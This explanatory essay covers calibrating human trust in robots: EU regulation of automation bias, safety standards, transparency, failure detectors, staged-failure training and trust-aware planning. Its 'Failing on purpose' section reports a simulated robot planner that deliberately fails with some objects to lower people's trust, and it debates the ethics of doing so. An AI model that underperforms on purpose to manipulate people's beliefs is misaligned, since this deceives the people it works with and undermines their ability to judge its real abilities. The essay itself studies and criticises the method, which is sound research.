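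If the application is meant for shared work and the instructions allow a worker to reach past the moving arm, doing so is intended use, not misuse. The arm then has to be safe enough for that reach, whatever the worker believes about the robot's eyes.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses overreliance more directly. Article 14, on human oversight, requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

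High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or identifying people by their faces, and the rules for it apply from 2 December 2027. The second is AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. This AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The rules for this group apply from 2 August 2028.

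Factory robots were going to be in the second group, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements to avoid regulating the same machine twice. The European Commission now has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act section containing Article 14, so the provision on automation bias may still apply to robot makers in some form. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

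It also matters which software counts as a safety component. A vision system that stops the arm when it detects a hand clearly does. Under the new law, AI counts if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, but not if it is used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or non-safety quality control. A program that chooses which part to pick up might therefore count or not, depending on whether something else reliably stops the arm when the program chooses wrongly.

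Ståhl and Romani (2026) worry in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that narrowing the definition further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. They describe an imaginary forklift driver whose truck is supposed to brake for people. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver later has no record that could show why.

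Even if Article 14's wording carried over unchanged, it might do little to protect the worker at the bench. It concerns people whose job is to oversee the system, and she may only be working next to it. It also suits a system that recommends decisions on a screen better than a robot arm that swings towards her. And making people aware that they tend to rely too much on machines is a form of user information, which ranks last in the order of protective measures.

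### When the robot warns and the user has to act

Some assistive robots protect people mainly by warning them. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, discusses robots such as Care-O-Bot, which can remind people to take medication or tell them they have left an appliance on. Designers want these robots to help people do things for themselves, an aim called "reablement", so the robot reports that the oven is on and the person has to get up and switch it off.

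Menon's main worry is that people will ignore the robot. She uses "social credibility" to mean how well a robot follows social norms, such as not interrupting too often or standing too close. If the robot loses too much credibility, its owner may dismiss its warnings or switch it off. Owners are particularly likely to dismiss a warning that contradicts what they believe, such as a warning that the oven is on when they think they turned it off. Menon suggests that a robot at risk of losing too much credibility should delay or drop less important interruptions, such as offering a drink, so that people still listen when it warns them about the oven.

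People could also make the opposite mistake and leave the checking to the robot. Suppose a woman checks her oven every night and catches 90% of the times she has left it on. She then gets a robot that detects 95% of these times, and she acts on 80% of its warnings, so the warnings lead her to turn the oven off 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80). If she stops checking because she has the robot, the share of times the oven stays on rises from 10% to 24%. If she keeps checking as well, and her misses are independent of the robot's, it falls to 2.4%.

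Silence is also hard to interpret, because the owner can't tell whether the robot has nothing to report or has failed to notice an oven left on. Menon would have the robot withhold only reminders that don't affect safety, but the owner may not know which ones those are.

People may overestimate a robot that they listen to. Menon cites research in which people were more willing to switch off a robot they saw as a mere device than one they saw as an intelligent, social being. Designers therefore have a safety reason to make the robot seem social. But in the robot-dog experiment, attentive behaviour also made people trust an incompetent robot's abilities more. An oven that turns itself off after an hour would avoid much of this conflict, because it would turn off whether or not anyone listened to the robot.

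### Care robots and robots that balance

The 2014 standard ISO 13482 covers personal care robots such as Care-O-Bot. A revision extends it to service robots in personal and commercial use, but not to industrial or medical robots. The revision also considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026.

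Existing safety standards don't fully cover legged and balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Companies were already using such robots when a new standard was proposed.

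That standard, ISO 25785-1, is still at an early stage. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so at least one more draft normally has to follow. It covers robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that restrict public access. A second part will cover how companies install and use them. Like the Machinery Regulation, the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

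The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it seems to cover a humanoid that an operator steers only some of the time.

Until the standard is finished, manufacturers have to work out how general rules apply to a robot that can fall over. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". For a two-legged robot, those aims can conflict. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

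### Should rules cover looks, claims and training?

The simplest argument for regulating only physical risk is that a limit on force protects people whatever they believe. An inspector can also measure force with a gauge, but nobody has a comparable instrument for how aware a robot seems. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups asked to delay parts of the Machinery Regulation, partly because they feared people would interpret some requirements differently. Rules about users' beliefs would probably make this problem worse.

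Ferraro and colleagues argue that the measures in technical standards consider only operators' physical characteristics, although cognitive and emotional ones also affect safety. Physical protection is rarely complete. If people have to avoid the remaining risk by predicting what the robot will do, anything that misleads them about the robot makes it more dangerous.

Rules on appearance seem the hardest to justify. The evidence on humanlike features is too mixed to show which one to ban, and a ban on eyes would also rule out eyes that correctly show where a robot's arm is about to move. The Machinery Regulation instead requires robots with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying autonomy, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and to explain what they are going to do and why. Such signals could prevent injuries,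 but a friendly face could also encourage fake dependability.

Marketing claims are easier to regulate because they can be true or false. If a company advertises that a robot arm stops for people, an inspector can test the arm and find that its sensors detect only a person's torso. EU law already prohibits misleading consumers, but the worker using the robot didn't buy it, and an advertisement can be misleading without containing a false statement. The Machinery Regulation lets companies show non-compliant machines at trade fairs if they inform visitors that the machines don't comply and aren't for sale. A company could meet this condition without telling visitors that a hidden operator was controlling the robot.

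The EU's AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but since July 2026 companies have only had to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level for anyone. The EU says a strict duty would not suit every company and would burden small ones in particular. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. Their argument is a reason not to let training replace a guard, though it doesn't justify leaving workers untrained.

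Regulators could also require manufacturers to test what users believe, without prescribing how a robot should look. Medical-device makers already test whether people can use their products safely. A robot maker could let 50 new users work with a robot arm for an hour, ask them whether it would stop for a hand coming in from the side, and compare their answers with what the arm does. This test couldn't prove that a misunderstanding is rare, because even if none of the 50 had it, up to about 6% of all users still could. But if 20 of them wrongly expected the arm to stop, the manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable that users would act on that belief, and would have to consider adding a sensor before adding another warning.

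## What brings trust into line with a robot's dependability?

If users wrongly expect a robot arm to stop for them, its manufacturer can improve the arm or try to correct the expectation. Correcting the expectation is hard because it means lowering people's trust in what the robot does badly without lowering their trust in what it does well. A sign reading "Robots are dangerous", for example, would make workers warier of good robots as well as bad ones.

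*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a remedy has worked. Researchers ask users to estimate something measurable, such as how often a robot succeeds or how far its sensors reach, and subtract the true value. Suppose an arm stops for a hand 60% of the time, and one worker guesses 90% while another guesses 30%. Their errors average to zero, even though the first worker trusts the arm too much and could be injured, so the paper recommends reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. Most experiments on remedies measure only whether trust went up or down, which can't show whether it became more accurate.

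### Modest design

Since people infer a robot's abilities from its looks and manner, designers can leave out features that suggest abilities it lacks. Pagliarani and colleagues call this matching rather than maximising. For example, if a robot's cameras sit on a post above the bench, its designers could leave off a head and paint a line around the area the cameras cover.

In 2010, Steffi Paepcke and Leila Takayama gave 24 people a description of a robot pet that set either high or low expectations, then let them meet the robot. The people with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent.

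People who heard the modest description expected less of the robot at first, but they ended up rating its competence higher than people who had heard it oversold. That gives companies a commercial reason to be modest, but it also raises a safety concern, because a company could use modesty to win more trust than its robot deserves. A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, though, and with six people for each combination of robot and description, the result needs repeating.

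Modesty can also go too far, because people who expect little of a robot seldom use it enough to find out that they were wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues consider underestimating a robot less serious than overestimating it, which can lead to unexpected contact.

A modest design isn't always easy to recognize. A soft gripper looks more modest than a steel one, and it spreads the force of a knock. But Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which a single brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly raised people's trust in robots, and they warn that softness alone doesn't guarantee limited force or reliable control. A software update can also change what a robot can do without changing its body.

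### What a robot should say about its limits

A robot that can talk can state its limits directly, and people adjust to such statements. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, 56 people each had three spoken conversations with an agent, and those whose agent described its capabilities spoke in significantly longer utterances. But longer utterances don't show that people understood the agent better.

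Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, compared five strategies with 24 people who played a collaborative game with a robot. In different parts of the game, the robot showed its proficiency, showed awareness of the situation, was open about itself, broke people's trust or tried to repair it. Breaking and repairing trust significantly affected how much people trusted the robot. Showing awareness of the situation made the robot seem more benevolent, but that impression does little to help people judge whether a robot's arm will stop.

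In a 2026 conference paper, Fischer and Jelínek worked towards a systematic model of how a robot's "transparency utterances" affect trust calibration. Such a model is needed because transparent statements can affect trust quite differently. "I can make mistakes" is true of every robot, so it gives a worker no reason to trust this one less than another. "The arm does not stop for hands to the left of the yellow line" is more specific. It lets her know where to keep her hand, and it corrects that one expectation without changing her trust in the robot's grip.

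A robot can also show a limit without words. In 2018, Minae Kwon, Sandy Huang and Anca Dragan programmed a robot to show what it was trying to do and why it couldn't, by moving as much like a successful attempt as its physical limits allowed. For example, an arm that can't lift a heavy cup might strain visibly against it instead of standing still. People understood the goal and the obstacle better, but they also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again.

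This side effect may be common. A robot that describes its blind spot fluently could seem too clever to have one, much as the attentive robot dog seemed good at puzzles. A worker who hears the same warning 300 times a shift will also stop listening. And the manufacturer can only write warnings about limits it has discovered.

*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that infer when a user holds a false belief and correct it. Such a robot could avoid repeating most reminders, because a worwho already keeps behind the line wouldn't need them. But the robot would have to infer her beliefs from her actions, and a worker who reaches past the arm may be in a hurry rather than mistaken.

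### Explaining how the robot works

Explanations should help people predict failures they have not been told about. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue that social robots should reveal their technical workings instead of imitating people. They tested this online with videos of a robot called Johnny, which learned the names of objects. Johnny recognised a cup only by a printed marker attached to it, and accepted "This is a cup" but not "It is a cup".

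The 122 participants saw an explanatory video, a live display of the robot's internal states, both, or neither. The video, shown first, avoided human terms by using "processed speech input" instead of "hear" for the microphone. The display included what the robot's camera had detected and which words the robot had recognised.

When the researchers asked what equipment the robot had for observing or interacting with its surroundings, people who had seen both the video and the display named an average of 0.8 more of the four relevant parts than people who had seen neither (p = 0.021). The display alone added only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how many relevant software abilities they named.

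Much of the gain may come from people remembering what the video told them. Those who had watched it mentioned the microphone, which it covered, far more often than the others did, but were no more likely to mention the speaker, which it left out. Someone who can list a robot's parts still has to work out that the camera can't see a marker facing sideways.

Explanations can also preserve unwarranted trust in a robot. Kox (2024) reports an experiment with 82 people in which trust stayed stable when a robot explained why it had departed from its expected behaviour, and fell when it gave no explanation. Whether trust should have fallen depends on how good the robot's reason was. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and co-workers had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier using an automated aid. After seeing the aid make errors, students distrusted even a reliable one, unless they knew why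 it might err. Knowing why increased their trust and reliance even when these were unwarranted.

Explaining an error seems to make it feel understood, and people may then treat it as solved. To avoid this, the explanation could include when the error will happen again. A worker who is told "The camera confuses bare metal with the tray in bright light" knows to watch for that mistake at noon. The explanation also has to be short. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that too much transparency overwhelms users and that automatically generated explanations can be long and disruptive.

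### Confidence displays and requests for help

A display of the robot's confidence might help the worker predict whether the next handover will go wrong, which a general explanation can't do. She could then save her attention for the doubtful handovers.

In 2013, Tove Helldin and co-workers put 59 people in a simulated automated car and showed some of them how well the car could cope at each moment. These drivers trusted the car less than the others and took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They seem to have focused on the driving when it needed their attention, which is close to ideal calibration of trust.

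Looking away would have been dangerous if the display had been wrong. A confidence display is accurate if the robot succeeds in 90% of the handovers for which it shows 90%, and the same holds at every other level. A robot that shows 99% but succeeds 80% of the time creates fake dependability more effectively than any face could, because people have good reason to believe numbers. The format of an estimate also affects how people use it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites research in which displays that rank uncertainty, for example as low, medium or high, were more effective at calibrating people's behavior, but it warns that remedies for miscalibrated trust don't always work.

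Learned policies generally don't come with an accurate estimate of how likely they are to succeed, so researchers build separate failure detectors. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models, a common kind of learned policy. The detector takes the numbers the model computes internally as it chooses an action and converts them into a single score for how likely the task is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs and tested it on tasks left out of training. They wanted it to warn early enough for the robot to stop, go back or ask for help.

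Sentinel, a failure detector discussed in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only successful runs and a description of the task. One part checks whether the policy's planned movements are consistent with those it planned a moment earlier, because erratic plans often precede failure. A policy can also fail while its plans remain steady, for instance by repeatedly wiping a spot that is already clean, so a second part uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. In a 2024 paper, Christopher Agia and co-workers reported that the two parts together detected 18% more failures than either alone.

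In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to give the warning sooner with a system that predicts the outcome of the proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot acts.

All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm. Many researchers use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from past runs. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these values. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a version in which the threshold changes during the task, because scores normally rise and fall even in successful runs.

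This guarantee covers only false alarms. It doesn't cover how many real failures the detector will catch, which is probably what the worker would assume was guaranteed. It also depends on the new run resembling the old ones, but learned policies tend to fail when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) tests whether training detectors on deliberately altered conditions makes them more robust.

The rarer failures are, the more likely an alarm is to be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful handovers.

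| In 1,000 handovers | Robot that fails 1 time in 8 | Robot that fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Real failures with an alarm** | 112.5 | 0.9 |
| **False alarms** | 44 | 50 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | 72% | 1.8% |
| **Failures without an alarm** | 12.5 | 0.1 |

A worker who takes 300 parts a shift from the better robot would get about 15 false alarms every shift and one real alarm about every four shifts. She would soon ignore the alarm. Engineers could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more failures.

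Requests for help have the same weakness, since a worker who has approved 50 harmless requests will probably approve the next one without looking. Naderi and colleagues suggest having a robot switch to human confirmation after repeated errors, which at least relies on its recent mistakes rather than on how sure it seems.

The more serious gap is that these detectors mostly look for task failures. For *FailureSpot*, the researchers marked the moment when a robot first missed its target, got stuck, stood idle or wandered about. An arm that picks up the right bracket but hits someone's hand on the way could count as a success. A steady green light would then correctly indicate that the arm is reliable, but it would also encourage people to believe, wrongly, that it is safe.

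### Training in which the robot fails

A worker who has never seen a failure may not know what one looks like. If the robot fails once in 1,000 handovers, she has a 3% chance of seeing a failure in a training session of 30 handovers, so trainers have to stage them.

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the researchers made the aid give some participants wrong diagnoses and only warned the others that it might. Later, when the aid was working, the people who had seen it fail checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. But participants overall still checked too little, and some followed a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small and used a screen rather than a robot, but it compared experience with warnings fairly directly.

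Warnings can have some effect. In a classroom experiment with 252 pupils, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, found that pupils asked for help more often if they had read that the tutoring program's on-screen character might make mistakes. But asking for help takes one click, whereas a worker who checks every part falls behind. The students who followed the friendly robot dog's wrong answers did so even though they had also heard that it might make mistakes.

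Workers seem to learn different things from staged failures and written figures. A staged failure shows a worker what to look for and how little time she has to react, but it misleads her about how often failures happen. If trainers show her three failures in 30 handovers, they also need to tell her that the real rate is nearer one in 1,000. Otherwise she may distrust a reliable robot, or notice after a month that the trainers exaggerated and stop checking.

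Training can also be too narrow. A worker who has seen the robot drop parts learns to watch its grip, which won't help when a hand is in the arm's way. Trainers can demonstrate that failure by having the robot hit a dummy hand, ideally with a part of the arm the worker wouldn't expect to move. But they can't stage failures that nobody has thought of, and no laboratory session can show whether the lesson would last through a year in which the robot made no mistakes.

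Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which users experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before they use it alone. They write that drivers of partly automated cars now learn those limits by watching the car fail on their first few drives. If a robot runs on a learned policy, users would need new sessions after an update, because their beliefs can otherwise stay fixed at what they saw in the first session.

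### Planning around the user's trust

Most of these remedies are the same for every user, although one worker may trust a robot too much and another too little. A trust-aware robot estimates how much each person trusts it and chooses its actions accordingly.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a robot with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

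Their robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object. The robot then goes through a cycle:

1. **Estimate trust.** The robot assigns a probability to each of the seven levels.
2. **Act.** It reaches for an object, and the person lets it continue or steps in.
3. **Update the estimate.** If the person lets it take something fragile, high trust becomes more likely. The outcome then changes trust, which tends to rise after a success and fall after a failure.
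4. **Plan ahead.** The robot chooses the next action that promises the most points over the rest of the task, including the effect of that action on trust.

To update its estimate, the robot needs a model of how trust affects what people do. Chen and colleagues convert a trust level *θ* into the person's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with a particular object, using *b* = *S*(*γθ* + *η*). The constants *γ* and *η* differ between objects, and *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The team gets no points if the person steps in, so the probability that the person lets the robot continue is *S*(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure).

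| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Chance of letting the robot continue if *b* = 50% | Chance if *b* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottle** | 1 | 0 | 62% | 71% |
| **Can of fish** | 2 | −4 | 27% | 80% |
| **Wine glass** | 3 | −9 | 5% | 86% |

The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show what the robot can learn from each object. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a person being doubtful (*b* = 50%) or confident (*b* = 90%). If the person lets it take a bottle, the probability that they are confident rises only to 53%. Letting it take the can raises that probability to 75%. The glass is the best test of trust, raising it to 95%, but it is also the worst object to drop.

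A second formula describes how trust changes. The new trust level is on average *αθ* + *β*, where *α* and *β* depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. The researchers estimated all the constants from 222 people who watched videos of the task, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object.

They then compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and always went for the most valuable object first. Both always succeeded unless someone stepped in. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, it scored significantly more points (p = 0.006), and people stepped in 31% less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot arm and 20 people, people stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

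The robot made no mistakes, so this experiment tested only a way to correct too little trust. Moving bottles first is also a slightly suspect way to raise trust, because a sealed bottle is much easier to handle than a wine glass. The same routine could lead people to let a robot try moving glasses even if it was bad at it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a single trust score can't represent trust in a robot's different functions. The model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4) and used at least three more constants.

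Later planners have extended the idea. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a person supervises the robot and can take over, and trust depends on how well the robot handles incidents. The planner in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) tries to align what the person and the robot each believe about the other's intentions and capabilities. This approach improved team performance and trust.

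### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then asked what a robot should do if it fails with the glass 90% of the time. The person should ideally step in, but someone who trusts the robot a lot won't. The researchers let the robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the points for a bottle to 0.3 so that dropping one would lose few points.

In simulation, the robot reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the simulated person stepped in, trust was probably low already, and the robot had no reason to fail on purpose. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, and by the time it reached for the glass, the person was likely to take over. This sequence followed from the points and the model of trust, and nobody programmed it directly.

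Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust. The difference is statistically significant but equals only about one broken glass in every 31 runs. It also depends on the model's assumptions about how people react to failure, since Chen and colleagues never tested deliberate failure on real people.

Both averages are negative because the robot keeps reaching for a glass that it will probably break. If it left the glass to the person and cleared everything else, it could earn up to 2.9 points. The model didn't include that option, and the arm couldn't speak. A robot that can say "Please take the glass, I usually drop it" has much less need to fake anything.

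The main objection to deliberate failure is that it manipulates people. The robot makes them believe it can't lift a bottle when it can, and they can't agree to this without knowing about it. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them on purpose, so the method depends on that trust and abuses it.

One can reply that a few bottles get dropped, but the deception serves the person's own goal and leaves them safer with the glass. Everything the robot does affects the person's trust, so a robot that doesn't take this into account still influences them, but carelessly. Many people would probably accept having been misled about the bottles if it prevented a serious injury.

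Having a robot fail on purpose works best when it has no honest way to warn people and its designers want what its users want. A company that sells robots may prefer more trust, and the same planner would aim for that if someone changed its rewards. The method can also undermine itself, because workers who hear that robots fail on purpose may dismiss a real failure as a test. That would be dangerous if, for example, a robot arm had just failed to stop for a worker's sleeve.

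Being open about the tests avoids some of this. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a scan of a real bag to keep screeners alert. The screeners know that this happens, and the machine identifies each false image right after the test. With its workers' agreement, a factory could likewise add faulty parts to a robot's output and reveal each one as soon as someone passes or catches it.

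A robot can also respond to overtrust with a simple prompt. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection became less reliable in bad weather. When people's choices suggested they were relying on it too much, a cue prompted them to reconsider. The cues significantly improved the match between people's trust and the drone's reliability, without any pretended failures. This remedy also depends on an accurate estimate of when the robot is unreliable.

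### Making the robot safe whatever people believe

All of these remedies depend on someone's beliefs or attention, which is why the law puts protective design before information. If the arm is light, padded and slow, a worker who wrongly thinks it has detected her gets only a bump. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which protects her even if she hasn't read the manual.

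When engineers can remove a hazard at reasonable cost, doing so is clearly better than improving trust. But this approach has limits, even for contact hazards. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a soft-looking robot can still do harm through its speed, its weight or energy stored in its springs. Limits on blunt force don't cover heat, electricity or chemicals, which need separate criteria. A frail patient or a premature baby also needs lower limits than a factory worker.

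Some protection also depends on the robot's own estimates. Pagliarani and colleagues define a safety margin as 1 − *F*/*F*max, where *F* is the contact force and *F*max is the highest force acceptable for that person and situation. A positive margin means the force is within the limit. The robot has to predict the margin before it moves, and a wrong guess about where the person's hand will be can make a dangerous movement look safe. They propose that the robot act only when a cautious lower estimate of the margin is positive, and otherwise fall back on a simpler, predefined action. Padding doesn't depend on this prediction, so it still works when the software is wrong.

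Many harmful failures don't involve the robot hitting anyone at all.

| Failure | Why a gentle arm doesn't help | A safeguard that doesn't rely on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **A care robot hands over the wrong pills** | The pills do the harm | A locked dispenser that checks the prescription |
| **A robot passes a cracked brake part** | The injury happens later, to a driver | A separate inspection machine |
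| **A lifting robot drops a patient** | The patient is hurt by the fall, and a weaker motor may make it likelier | A mechanical catch that holds if the power fails |
| **A guide robot leads people to a blocked exit** | The robot never touches them | Doors that always open from the inside |

The third column shows that engineers can often apply the same principle to the robot's work as well as its body. Each safeguard still leaves some risks uncovered. The dispenser can't detect that the doctor prescribed the wrong drug, and a door that opens doesn't help if there is fire behind it. People may also trust the safeguard too much. A nurse who believes the dispenser catches every error may stop reading labels. To decide whether that is reasonable, she needs to know how often the robot and the dispenser are wrong about the same pill.
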